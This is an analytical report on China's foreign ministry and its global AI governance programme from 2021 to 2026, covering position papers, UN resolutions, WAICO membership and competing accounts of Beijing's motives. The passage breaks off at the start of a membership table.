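# China's foreign ministry and global AI governance: aims, strategy and results

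## The foreign ministry's role and the competing accounts of its aims

Global AI governance is the loose set of rules, institutions and shared principles that states use to try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Most are new, and few are binding. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has promoted its own programme since October 2023, after earlier papers on narrower topics such as AI ethics. The programme centres on the United Nations and on help for the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific (the "Global South", in which China includes itself). In July 2026 it gained a treaty organisation in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chinese officials and outside analysts disagree about the programme's aims.

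### Who conducts China's AI diplomacy

The foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control handles its AI governance work, which now includes training courses and technology-sharing. The ministry's official page for the department lists its functions as arms control, disarmament, non-proliferation, export control and international security, and does not mention AI. Yet the department keeps China's main AI texts among its position papers. The ministry's *Artificial Intelligence Issues* lists seven of them, dated from November 2022 to September 2025, and only one is specifically about military uses.

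Its director general, Sun Xiaobo, is also Coordinator for AI Affairs. He led China's delegation to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026 as director general. Speaking as coordinator at a meeting in Xi'an in August, which the UN's deputy secretary-general attended, he gave the fullest recent statement of the ministry's position.

More senior officials handle the larger occasions. Vice Minister Ma Zhaoxu set out WAICO's goals for foreign delegates in July 2025, a few hours after China's premier announced the idea. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement a year later, according to the foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). In New York, China's UN mission does this work under Ambassador Fu Cong, who also co-chairs the Group of Friends, an informal group of member states that promotes AI training and assistance.

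Ma Xinmin, the ministry's legal adviser in May 2024, has spoken more bluntly than most of his colleagues. That month he told the Chinese Society of International Law that AI governance had to balance four disputes, over who leads it, how to regulate, whether data should be sovereign or shared, and how to weigh AI development against national security and human rights. Geopolitechs' *Legal adviser of China's foreign ministry*, a newsletter's translation and commentary, calls these "four battles" and finds a "battle mindset" in them. That may be too strong, since the Chinese word, *zheng*, can also mean a dispute and Ma called for balance, though he did list the dispute over leadership first.

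### Why the ministry does not regulate models

Foreign ministry officials cannot tell a Chinese AI company what to do. A firm that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public deals with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, algorithms and data security and registers such services. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, steers investment and computing infrastructure. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the Ministry of Commerce handles export controls. The science ministry, the police, the state security service and the army also share responsibility for AI.

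According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on prospective US–China talks, the foreign ministry represents China in international talks and can frame broad principles, but it "lacks the technical capacity, rank, and budget" to direct the agencies that manage AI at home. The ministry relies on outsiders for expertise, notably an institute at Tsinghua University whose honorary dean, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister.

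In September 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risks of AI. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, relayed policy made by others, pointing to a new version of the country's AI safety framework, which Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) attributed to "relevant authorities".

The foreign ministry also shares the international side of AI policy with other agencies. When Wang Yi launched a white paper on global governance in June 2026, the planning commission's deputy head, Zhou Haibing, answered the question on AI, according to *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026). A month later, the planning commission and the cyberspace regulator each published their own international AI proposals.

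The foreign ministry's diplomats promote Chinese openness, especially open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. But *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (Chatham House, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreign users should still be able to download the companies' models. By the Asia Society's account of who controls what, the ministry could argue its case but could not make the decision, which affects how far other governments can rely on its promises.

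### What a UN resolution can do

The UN General Assembly has 193 members with one vote each. Its resolutions are recommendations that do not bind states, except on matters such as the UN's own budget. Treaties bind the states that ratify them. The Security Council can also issue binding decisions, but China, the United States and three other countries can each veto them. The Assembly adopts a text "by consensus" when no member insists on a vote. Consensus is weaker than unanimous support because a government that dislikes a text may still choose not to contest it.

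Developing countries are a majority in the UN General Assembly, and their main negotiating bloc, the Group of 77, has more than 130 members, about two-thirds of the total. A proposal that most of them support can therefore pass over American objections, although it cannot compel the United States to do anything. The sponsor benefits through norm-setting, in which other states come to treat certain principles as the proper standard, whether or not anyone can enforce them. In 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building, the UN's term for the training, equipment, models and advice that help a country develop or use AI itself.

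### The theory of change

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an actor expects its actions to produce the result it wants. The one below is reconstructed from the work of several analysts. Chinese officials state only some of its steps openly.

1. Place rule-making in the UN, where every state has a seat. China states this openly and often. Fu Cong told delegates in July 2026 that China sees the UN as "the main channel and the main platform" for governing AI, as China Daily (2026) reported.

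2. Win over developing countries with capacity-building and with cheap open-weight models. China openly offers both. It presents them as help, and the idea that they are meant to buy goodwill comes from analysts.

3. Align those countries' positions in groups that China leads, such as WAICO and the Group of Friends. China states about half of this. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, said that China would use WAICO to coordinate countries' development strategies, "governance rules and technical standards". The other half is a prediction by Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University. Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, expects China to build a preliminary consensus inside WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN.

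4. Turn the shared positions into norms of sovereignty (each state governs AI in its own way) and non-discrimination (no state shuts another out of the technology). This too is open. Ma hoped that WAICO would "gradually form a broadly agreed global AI governance framework", with standards and norms to match.

5. Use those norms to protect China's domestic system from outside pressure, to open markets for Chinese firms and to weaken support for US technology controls. This is mostly inference, though officials come close to the commercial part. Ma wanted WAICO to be "a platform connecting supply with demand" and to break down barriers to the flow of "production factors" across borders. Sun (2026), in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, called for breaking "resource bottlenecks". That sounds like a reference to restrictions on advanced chips, but he named no country.

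This strategy could fail at several steps. Governments can take the training and free models in step 2 without ever reaching step 3. Basu thinks many are doing this, using Chinese products and attending Chinese seminars without endorsing China's programme. The offer also depends on the quality of the models, which diplomats do not control. Chatham House argues that China's overtures would gain little support without good models. It points to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came out just before the July 2026 conference in Shanghai and ranked near the best American systems at a much lower price. The last step looks the weakest. A General Assembly norm cannot repeal American export controls, which are American law. At most, it could make third countries less willing to help enforce them.

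### The American position since 2025

Several accounts describe China's effort as at least partly a response to the United States, whose policy changed sharply when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Basu traces the shift through two summits. In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance made winning the AI race the priority and treated safety concerns as a hindrance. In New Delhi a year later, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said the administration wanted the world to use the "American AI stack", meaning everything from chips and data centres to models and applications.

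The official text, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, calls for spreading American AI systems, hardware and standards throughout the world, and its international chapter includes an item on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. According to Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, the plan recommends using the American position in those bodies to argue for approaches that promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". It does not tell American diplomats to leave the bodies. An executive order on exporting the American AI stack accompanied the plan, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*.

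By 2026 Washington's tone had hardened. In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) described his speech as a refusal of any global framework. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Washington had also cut its cyber diplomacy staff and left two international bodies that worked on digital rights and cyber training. In Basu's view, this gave China an opening.

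China's programme began before Trump's return and the American retreat from diplomacy that gave it an opening. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, the statement of principles behind later Chinese proposals, in October 2023, and the resolution on capacity-building passed in 2024. Both came after October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. If the programme began as a response to American policy, the chip controls are a more likely trigger than the later retreat.

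### Four accounts of motive

China presents its aim as fairness. Sun told his audience in Xi'an that a few countries or companies must not monopolise AI, and that developing countries need a larger voice in the rules. Developing countries do have unmet needs in AI. At Fu's briefing in New York in July 2026, a Zambian diplomat, Moses Jeres, said that computing power remained the binding constraint for most African countries. Pakistan's ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, said that developing countries needed data, computing capacity and models to build on, not only access to finished products. Both men also praised the Shanghai conference, but their praise is weak evidence because they were guests of the Chinese mission and a Chinese state newspaper reported their words. The needs they listed are more useful as a standard for judging what China delivers.

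Basu thinks China's purpose is to legitimise state control. In his view, China sees AI governance as a way to entrench the state's power and wants global norms to mirror its own, much as the United States once shaped the internet's rules to suit its values and companies. His main evidence is the history of internet governance, where China resisted American norms for decades and exported networks and surveillance equipment. The analogy is reasonable, but he concedes that information controls in countries such as India and Indonesia mainly reflect domestic politics, and his example of a Chinese model that censors talk of protest abroad is hypothetical. It would take less evidence to support a more modest version of his claim, that China may care little how others govern AI so long as they do not object to how China does it.

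Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, sees the aim as making other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 conference, she called the popularity of Chinese open models a rare chance to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack" and described WAICO as a way to push the Global South onto it. Ma's remarks about supply and demand fit this account well. Schaefer also said that she would not believe WAICO was gaining real traction until a broader range of countries joined. That is a good test of success, but it would provide little evidence of motive, since a large membership would be consistent with every account here.

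Chatham House argues that China is courting the Global South to use those countries' agency to help set international norms, and that the popularity of Chinese models strengthens China's claim to lead. This overlaps with Basu's view, but Basu focuses on what the rules would contain, while Chatham House is chiefly concerned with China leading the process.

Much of what China does is consistent with all of these accounts. In September 2026, for example, it held a workshop in Beijing on AI capacity-building for representatives of 37 countries, and the aim could have been fairness, censorship, customers or votes. Observations that one account predicts and another does not are more informative.

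| Account | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| China's own: fair access for all | China pays for computing power and skills that recipients can use with any supplier, and helps governments that disagree with it | China ties its help to Chinese vendors or to political support |
| Basu: legitimising state control | Chinese negotiators hold out for sovereignty language, or against human-rights language, even when it costs them votes or delays aid | They readily accept strong human-rights safeguards to get a text on capacity-building through |
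| Schaefer: drawing countries onto Chinese technology | WAICO's programmes run on Chinese chips, cloud services and models, and members find it costly to switch | China funds systems that make it easy to leave Chinese suppliers |
| Chatham House: using the Global South's agency to set rules | WAICO members bring joint texts to the UN on points where they used to differ | China lets WAICO become a training provider and does not seek common positions |

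A ban on foreign downloads of Chinese models would be especially informative, because it would count against two of the accounts but not against Basu's. It would count against China's own account because it would take a cheap tool away from poor countries, and against Schaefer's because China would give up a source of other countries' dependence on it.

Each account may also be right about a different part of the Chinese state. The planning commission has reasons to want markets, the cyberspace regulator has reasons to want its methods accepted abroad, and diplomats at the UN need votes. A programme that served all of them would win support in Beijing more easily than one that served only the foreign ministry, which lacks the rank to impose one.

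## What China's official statements say, and how they changed from 2021 to 2026

The foreign ministry's first statements on AI, in 2021, were about weapons. Later statements dealt with ethics, then broad principles, and, from 2024, aid and new institutions. Over the same years, China at first asked rich countries to help poor ones and later began offering help itself.

| Date | Text | Main emphasis | Role given to the UN |
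|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Position paper on military AI | Arms races, human control of weapons | No special role; China wanted a "universal international regime" |
| November 2022 | Position paper on AI ethics | Ethics review, data, privacy | None in the recommendations; China wanted an international agreement on ethics |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Sovereignty, equal rights to develop AI | A place to discuss a new institution for governing AI |
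| September 2024 | AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, as Wang Yi presented it | Training, infrastructure and models for developing countries | Home of a governance mechanism open to every state |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Adoption, infrastructure, open source, standards | "Main channel" |
| September 2025 | AI+ International Cooperation Initiative | Using AI in public services, science, industry and culture | Only its development goals come up |
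| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech | WAICO, training places, regional centres | An "important role" |
| August 2026 | Sun Xiaobo's Xi'an speech | Xi's four main points again | "Main channel" |

### From weapons to general principles

Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented the 2021 paper in Geneva at a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Xinhua (2021) reported that he called it China's first proposal for regulating military AI. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) asked states not to seek absolute military advantage, to keep weapons under human control and to ensure that people could suspend them at any time. Under the last of its eight headings, on help for developing countries, China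 asked developed countries to strengthen poorer countries' "governance capacity" but offered no help of its own.

China took its 2022 ethics paper to a meeting on the same treaty, according to *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2022). The venue was odd because most of the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) concerns civilian matters, such as privacy, biased data, ethics reviews of algorithms and compensation when products go wrong. China probably chose it because the arms control department handled the subject and its diplomats already attended those meetings. China also asked governments to build ethical systems "suited to their national conditions", a qualification it has repeated in various forms since.

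The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reduced military AI to a single sentence. In 2021 China had described sovereignty as something that a state with superior AI might violate by force. The ministry now also applied the idea to trade, saying that anyone supplying AI products abroad should respect the customer country's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. It added that all countries, whatever their "social system", should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and that the technology should be available on open-source terms. It also supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on creating an institution to govern AI. The ministry again ended with assistance for developing countries, and did not say who would provide it.

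### From principles to aid and institutions

Wang Yi (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, announced a plan at the UN in September 2024 with ten actions in five areas: infrastructure, industrial uses and model development, training, data and language resources, and safety. Most of the pledges were loose ("China is ready to work with other countries"), but the pledge to hold ten AI workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries, was easy to check. He also proposed the Group of Friends and warned that judging AI governance solely by "one's own values" would divide countries.

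The Chinese foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is much broader. Its thirteen points include data centres, energy and water standards, government use of AI, and work with the international bodies that set technical standards. Safety is the tenth point. The point on capacity-building includes "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry", which is trade promotion as much as aid. The language on openness also became more careful. In 2023 the ministry wanted AI technologies to be available to the public under open-source terms and stated no exceptions, but the 2025 plan calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources. This wording leaves room for a government to decide what is sensitive.

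Two months later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), which is almost entirely about putting AI to use. It proposes five "campaigns", for public well-being, scientific progress, industry, culture and training skilled people. It hardly mentions rules or risks, apart from a line about development and security reinforcing each other.

Xi added larger promises in July 2026, when he first appeared in person at the Shanghai conference. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised AI application centres with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Rebecca Arcesati explained in *Xi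 Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that outsiders had previously seen only summaries of his fullest speeches on AI, which he gave to closed Politburo study sessions.

He also celebrated the founding of WAICO, which is a bigger departure from the 2023 initiative than Chinese officials acknowledge. In 2023 the ministry wanted the UN to host the discussion about a new institution. The ministry calls WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization", which follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is not part of the UN. Ma Zhaoxu had tried to reconcile the two approaches in September 2025, when the UN launched its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance, by expressing hope that WAICO and the Dialogue would reinforce each other. They may, but WAICO has 29 members and its headquarters in Shanghai, and the full UN membership of 193 did not take part in designing it.

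This may also explain why Xi never called the UN the "main channel" in his speech. In the English version, he asked countries to "recognize the important role" of the UN. His Chinese wording is a little stronger, closer to "make real use of", but it also lacks the standard phrase. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at the same ceremony, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so Xi was not simply tailoring his words to an audience with no interest in the UN. Perhaps the phrase seemed awkward alongside the launch of a body outside the UN.

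Dropping the phrase does not look like a change of policy, because Sun restored it in Xi'an five weeks later. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reported that Fu Cong used it at the Security Council in September. When a reporter asked that month whether new talks with the United States marked a shift in China's position, the ministry's spokesperson repeated that the UN should be the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In November Fu extended the phrase to all technology governance, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

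Xi and Sun both traced China's efforts from the 2023 initiative through the UN resolution on capacity-building, the 2024 plan and the AI+ initiative to WAICO. Both left out the papers on weapons and ethics. They also left out the thirteen-point plan of 2025, perhaps for the technical reason that the Shanghai conference formally published it. After the 2023 initiative, which states principles, every item on their list is about aid, practical uses of AI or institutions.

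Other Chinese agencies have taken up some subjects the foreign ministry once covered. In July 2026 the planning commission and other departments issued a plan for cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power, open source and training, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The industry ministry helped guide a separate plan on the international governance of AI ethics, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). Arms control diplomats had presented China's views on that subject four years earlier.

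### Objections that lasted

China continued to raise its older concerns. In April 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs sent the UN another paper on military AI, which referred to the 2021 one. Fu spent part of his September 2026 speech on arms races and on having humans make the final decision.

China has complained about technology restrictions since at least 2021. In its paper that year, it objected to "overstretching the notion of national security" and asked for the removal of "man-made barriers" in science and technology. The paper came out ten months before the American controls on advanced chips, so those controls cannot have started the complaint, though they may have sharpened it. Washington had already restricted sales to particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei. A month after the chip controls, China condemned "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development"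 in its ethics paper. In its 2023 initiative, it went further and opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain.

The word "oppose" occurs four times in the English text of the 2023 initiative and in neither 2025 text. The closest they come is a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers". China had not dropped its objection to such barriers, though. Ma Zhaoxu repeated it at the UN two days after the AI+ launch, and Xi did so in Shanghai. China probably wrote the 2025 texts for other governments to support, since a country that needs good relations with Washington can more comfortably endorse fewer barriers than denounce coercion.

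### What a count of UN speeches found

Reading only a few prominent texts can mislead, because officials choose which texts to make prominent. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) uses a wider sample of 794 Chinese-language speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025. The two researchers, at the University of Łódź in Poland, labelled passages with seven themes: AI, development, society, economy, governance, security, and "hegemony and the West". They then counted how often the AI label appeared on the same passage as each of the others.

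AI was a minor subject, accounting for 322 of the 8,451 labelled segments (3.8%). Those segments produced 412 links with other themes. The middle column below shows each theme's share of those links, so the 40% for development does not mean that 40% of speeches about AI mentioned it. The right-hand column, calculated from the study's totals, shows how common each theme was in the segments that were not about AI.

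| Theme | Share of links with AI | Share of all non-AI segments |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Governance | 29.4% | 7.9% |
| Security | 13.1% | 23.7% |
| Society | 8.7% | 23.9% |
| Economy | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| Hegemony and the West | 1.7% | 2.9% |

AI's largest link is with development, which Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło stress. But Chinese diplomats talk about development whatever the subject, and AI is only slightly more tied to it than one would expect. Governance stands out far more, making up about 8% of what the diplomats otherwise talk about and 29% of AI's links. The comparison is rough because links and segments are different units, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. At the UN, at least, Chinese diplomats present AI as a question of who makes the rules as well as one of aid.

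The study covers only two years, both after the 2023 initiative, so it cannot show whether the emphasis moved away from weapons and ethics. The researchers also do not report whether a second person checked the labels.

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło's main conclusion is that Chinese diplomats keep invoking "fairness", "inclusiveness" and "people-centred development" but rarely define them. The researchers call this "normative ambiguity" and consider it deliberate. Governments that censor the internet and governments that don't can both endorse people-centred AI, because neither has to change anything. China therefore gains a broad coalition, avoids legal commitments and leaves outsiders few specific promises to hold it to.

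It is easy to confirm that the statements are vague, but harder to establish whether the vagueness is deliberate. Diplomats from most countries speak vaguely when they want consensus, and the study includes no American, European or Indian speeches for comparison. There is some evidence that it is deliberate, because Chinese officials can be quite exact about aid (ten workshops, 5,000 places, 30 countries) but almost never are about rules. This evidence is only suggestive, since any government finds it easier to put a number on its own spending than to define a rule that others must accept.

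The researchers also list subjects that the speeches avoid, including surveillance, cross-border data flows, intellectual property and enforcement. This is less true of China's written plans. The 2025 Action Plan calls for the "lawful, orderly and free flow of data" and suggests exploring a global platform for sharing it. The plan also calls on governments to respect patents and software copyrights, but it does not address surveillance or enforcement.

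### The legal adviser's four disputes

Only seven of the 412 links connected AI to hegemony or the West, or eight counting references to the United States. Ma Xinmin, the ministry's legal adviser, sounded quite different in May 2024, early in the study period. He named four disputes, from one over leadership to one over development, security and human rights, which would make a fair list of disagreements between China and the United States.

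The obvious explanation is that Ma was speaking to Chinese international lawyers, while the diplomats in New York were speaking to governments whose support they wanted. The ministry's public statements also fit this explanation. In June 2026 its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that AI should not become a field of confrontation among major powers (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*).

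But the contrast is smaller than it first looks. The phrase "between the West and the East" comes from Geopolitechs' headline, and Ma did not divide the world that way in the translated passages. He credited the European Union with leading on AI legislation and noted without complaint that a draft European convention might become the first AI treaty. The UN speeches also include some sharper language. In late 2024, Fu told the Security Council that China firmly opposed "small circles" aimed at specific nations. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło quote this remark and describe an implicit critique of the West, so their count probably missed criticism that named nobody.

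Ma and Fu both described a conflict, but Ma presented it as competing claims that needed balancing, while Fu presented it as a wrong that a few countries were doing to all the rest. Fu's version is more useful for winning developing countries' votes. One speech by a lawyer, whose job is to identify points of dispute, is not enough to show how much of the difference comes from the audience. Comparing what the same official says in Chinese to colleagues and in New York to delegates would help.

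### Individual rights and the right of states to choose

Ma also told the lawyers that international human rights law had an important guiding role in AI. The phrase "human rights" does not appear in the 2023 initiative, either text from 2025 or Xi's speech. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) considers such gaps a central feature of China's programme. She argues that China puts state sovereignty first, gives non-governmental groups a small role, and promises nothing on freedom of expression or access to information. In her view, clauses telling foreign suppliers to obey local law help normalise putting state authority before international rights standards. China pursued the same aim in internet governance.

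She connects this to Chinese AI models. Chinese rules require generative AI providers to uphold "core socialist values", and the resulting restrictions can remain when a foreign developer adapts a Chinese model. Her best example is a Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen. The China Media Project, a research group, found that the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government.

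Wang is right about expression. China has mentioned privacy and bias regularly since 2022, but the closest it came to a right to information was a line in the ethics paper about the public's "rights of knowledge and meaningful participation", which was not repeated in the 2023 initiative or the 2025 plan. Her point about non-governmental groups needs some qualification. China welcomed companies, research institutes and civil organisations in 2021 and 2023, and the last point of the 2025 plan is about "multi-stakeholder" governance. However, that point mostly offers them dialogue. It encourages companies to learn from one another and think tanks to set up forums, but gives none of them a share in decisions.

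In July 2026 China submitted a paper on cyber governance to a UN meeting in New York. In *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced a new principle of "digital sovereignty". Tao and Sun (2026) reported in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* that, under this principle, countries are free to choose their own AI technologies, products and services, and nobody should force them to take sides. The timing suited China's argument, because on 12 June the US government had moved to block people outside the United States from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company had suspended access to them worldwide.

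The principle is a somewhat persuasive reply to Washington, but it does not answer Wang, because the choice belongs to governments and a citizen who objects to their government's choice gains nothing from it. It is also unclear how far China would extend the principle. Sun said in Xi'an that China supports other countries in building models in their own languages. But Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina writing in the same forum as Arcesati, finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to reduce its dependence on Chinese models by building one on its own government data and minority languages. She also thinks Washington's scepticism about such statements matters little, because they are aimed at the much larger group of countries with no leading AI company of their own.

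The texts are good evidence of that audience and of what China wants to put first, but poor evidence of motive. A government could have written the clause on digital sovereignty to shield small countries from American pressure or to shield its own censorship. The texts also can't show whether China keeps to them. In May 2024 China and France jointly declared that AI should respect linguistic and cultural diversity. Wang compares that declaration with a later report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which found that China was using AI models in minority languages to deepen its surveillance of the people who speak them.

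## What votes, memberships and programmes show about China's influence

China's conduct is a better test of its strategy than its statements are. The longest record of that conduct is at the UN, and it begins with a text that no country opposed.

### The 2024 resolution and the groups around it

The General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus on 1 July 2024, with American support and more than 140 co-sponsors. In March it had also adopted by consensus an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. The two governments were still backing each other's texts, so the July consensus is poor evidence that anyone preferred China's approach to Washington's. It does show that China could write a resolution almost every government would accept.

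The resolution was also an early test of the fourth step in the theory of change, turning shared positions into norms. It called for an open business environment for AI that did not discriminate between countries. The Biden administration accepted this wording, but five months later its policy moved the other way when it extended its restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking tools to China.

Wang Yi proposed the Group of Friends in September 2024, after the resolution had been tabled, so Basu is mistaken when he writes that the group tabled it. He puts the group's size at eighty, counting both countries and UN entities. Its members' events and seminars give Chinese diplomats a regular audience, but this is some way short of the third step, in which countries align their positions.

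The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic grouping in which China and Russia are the leading powers, is a better example of alignment. In September 2025 it issued a statement on AI that backed a core role for the UN and welcomed the 2024 resolution, China's capacity-building plan and the Group of Friends, according to GMT8 Press (2025). The statement's opening lines, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, name nine member states, all of which have since signed the WAICO agreement. India, the tenth member, is neither named there nor among the signatories. China can evidently get governments that already belong to a grouping with it to agree on joint language, but this is a more modest achievement than winning over the Global South.

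### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

China played a smaller part in creating the UN's two newer AI bodies than its diplomats' enthusiasm for them might suggest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of all 193 member states, which companies, researchers and civil society also attend. An advisory body appointed by António Guterres recommended a panel and a dialogue, member states agreed to them in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly set them up a year later. China and most other governments supported this. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026.

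By February 2026, the United States had turned against part of the project. That month, the Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The vote shows American isolation more clearly than Chinese leadership, though China benefits from both. The United States still took part in the Dialogue, sending a White House science adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

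The consultations before the Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, are the best evidence of what governments want. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing and meeting summary, that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. There is therefore real demand among governments for the capacity-building that China offers.

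China did not necessarily create the demand for capacity-building. Developing countries have asked for technology and training at the UN since the 1970s, and governments without data centres know they lack them without China's prompting. Stronger evidence of China's influence would be governments ranking capacity-building higher after 2024 than before, but these were the first consultations of their kind, so there is no earlier ranking to compare.

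The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. Its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the Panel has a three-year term. If China wants the UN to be the main channel, as it says, its diplomats should work hard to renew the Dialogue. Letting it lapse while building up WAICO would suggest that they had come to prefer WAICO, which has its headquarters in Shanghai.

### Votes on military AI

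The Panel and the Dialogue deal only with civilian AI. Military AI is a harder test, because limits on it would apply to China's own armed forces.

In 2023 China endorsed a general call for responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague. It attended the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, but did not join the 61 countries that endorsed a more detailed "blueprint". At the third, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, but China and the United States did not. China's UN votes are also mixed. In December 2023 it abstained on the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 152 votes to 4. A year later it voted for a broader resolution on military AI that Russia and North Korea opposed. In November 2024 Xi also agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

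None of these texts is binding, so no one could have enforced the commitments China turned down. China has tended to accept broad principles close to those in its own 2021 paper and to hold back from more specific texts written by other governments. The American refusal in Spain suggests that this behaviour is partly typical of large military powers. Still, China has been selective about accepting the restraint it has asked of others since 2021.

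### Training promised and training delivered

Capacity-building has more figures attached to it than any other part of the programme, but most of them are promises. The number of countries represented at China's workshops, a crude measure of their reach, has stayed about the same, with nearly 40 at the first workshop in 2024 and 37 at the one in Beijing in September 2026.

Xi's offer of 5,000 training places over five years comes to 1,000 a year, or fewer than eight per country if they are spread evenly across the Group of 77. That is too few to give a country an AI workforce. But even a few trained officials could matter a good deal in a small ministry that is drafting its first AI strategy, and they might remember that China trained them.

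In October 2026, at a forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, China released a progress report on its 2024 capacity-building plan. Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked about it, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun talked about digital sovereignty and the voice of developing countries, and invited more states to join WAICO. In Xinhua's account, he did not say how many workshops China had held, how many people it had trained, or whether it had met its target of ten workshops by the end of 2025. If China had comfortably beaten the target, he would have had good reason to say so. His silence is therefore some evidence that it had not, but the evidence is weak because spokespeople often stick to themes.

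There are some actual projects. At the Shanghai conference in July, the planning commission published a collection of successful AI applications covering more than 20 countries. China had also opened an AI centre for the BRICS countries in Shanghai in January 2025, and it has another with Laos. But the collection leaves out failures, and the opening of a centre is little evidence of what it does afterwards.

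Computing power is the harder problem. Zambia's diplomat called it the binding constraint for most African countries. According to the UN Panel's first report, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. Chinese companies are also short of advanced chips. China can give away courses and models, but it has much less computing power to spare.

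### Who joined WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Then, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Another eight signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

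The names below come from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards. SESEC lists Russia under Asia, but it appears under Europe here.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
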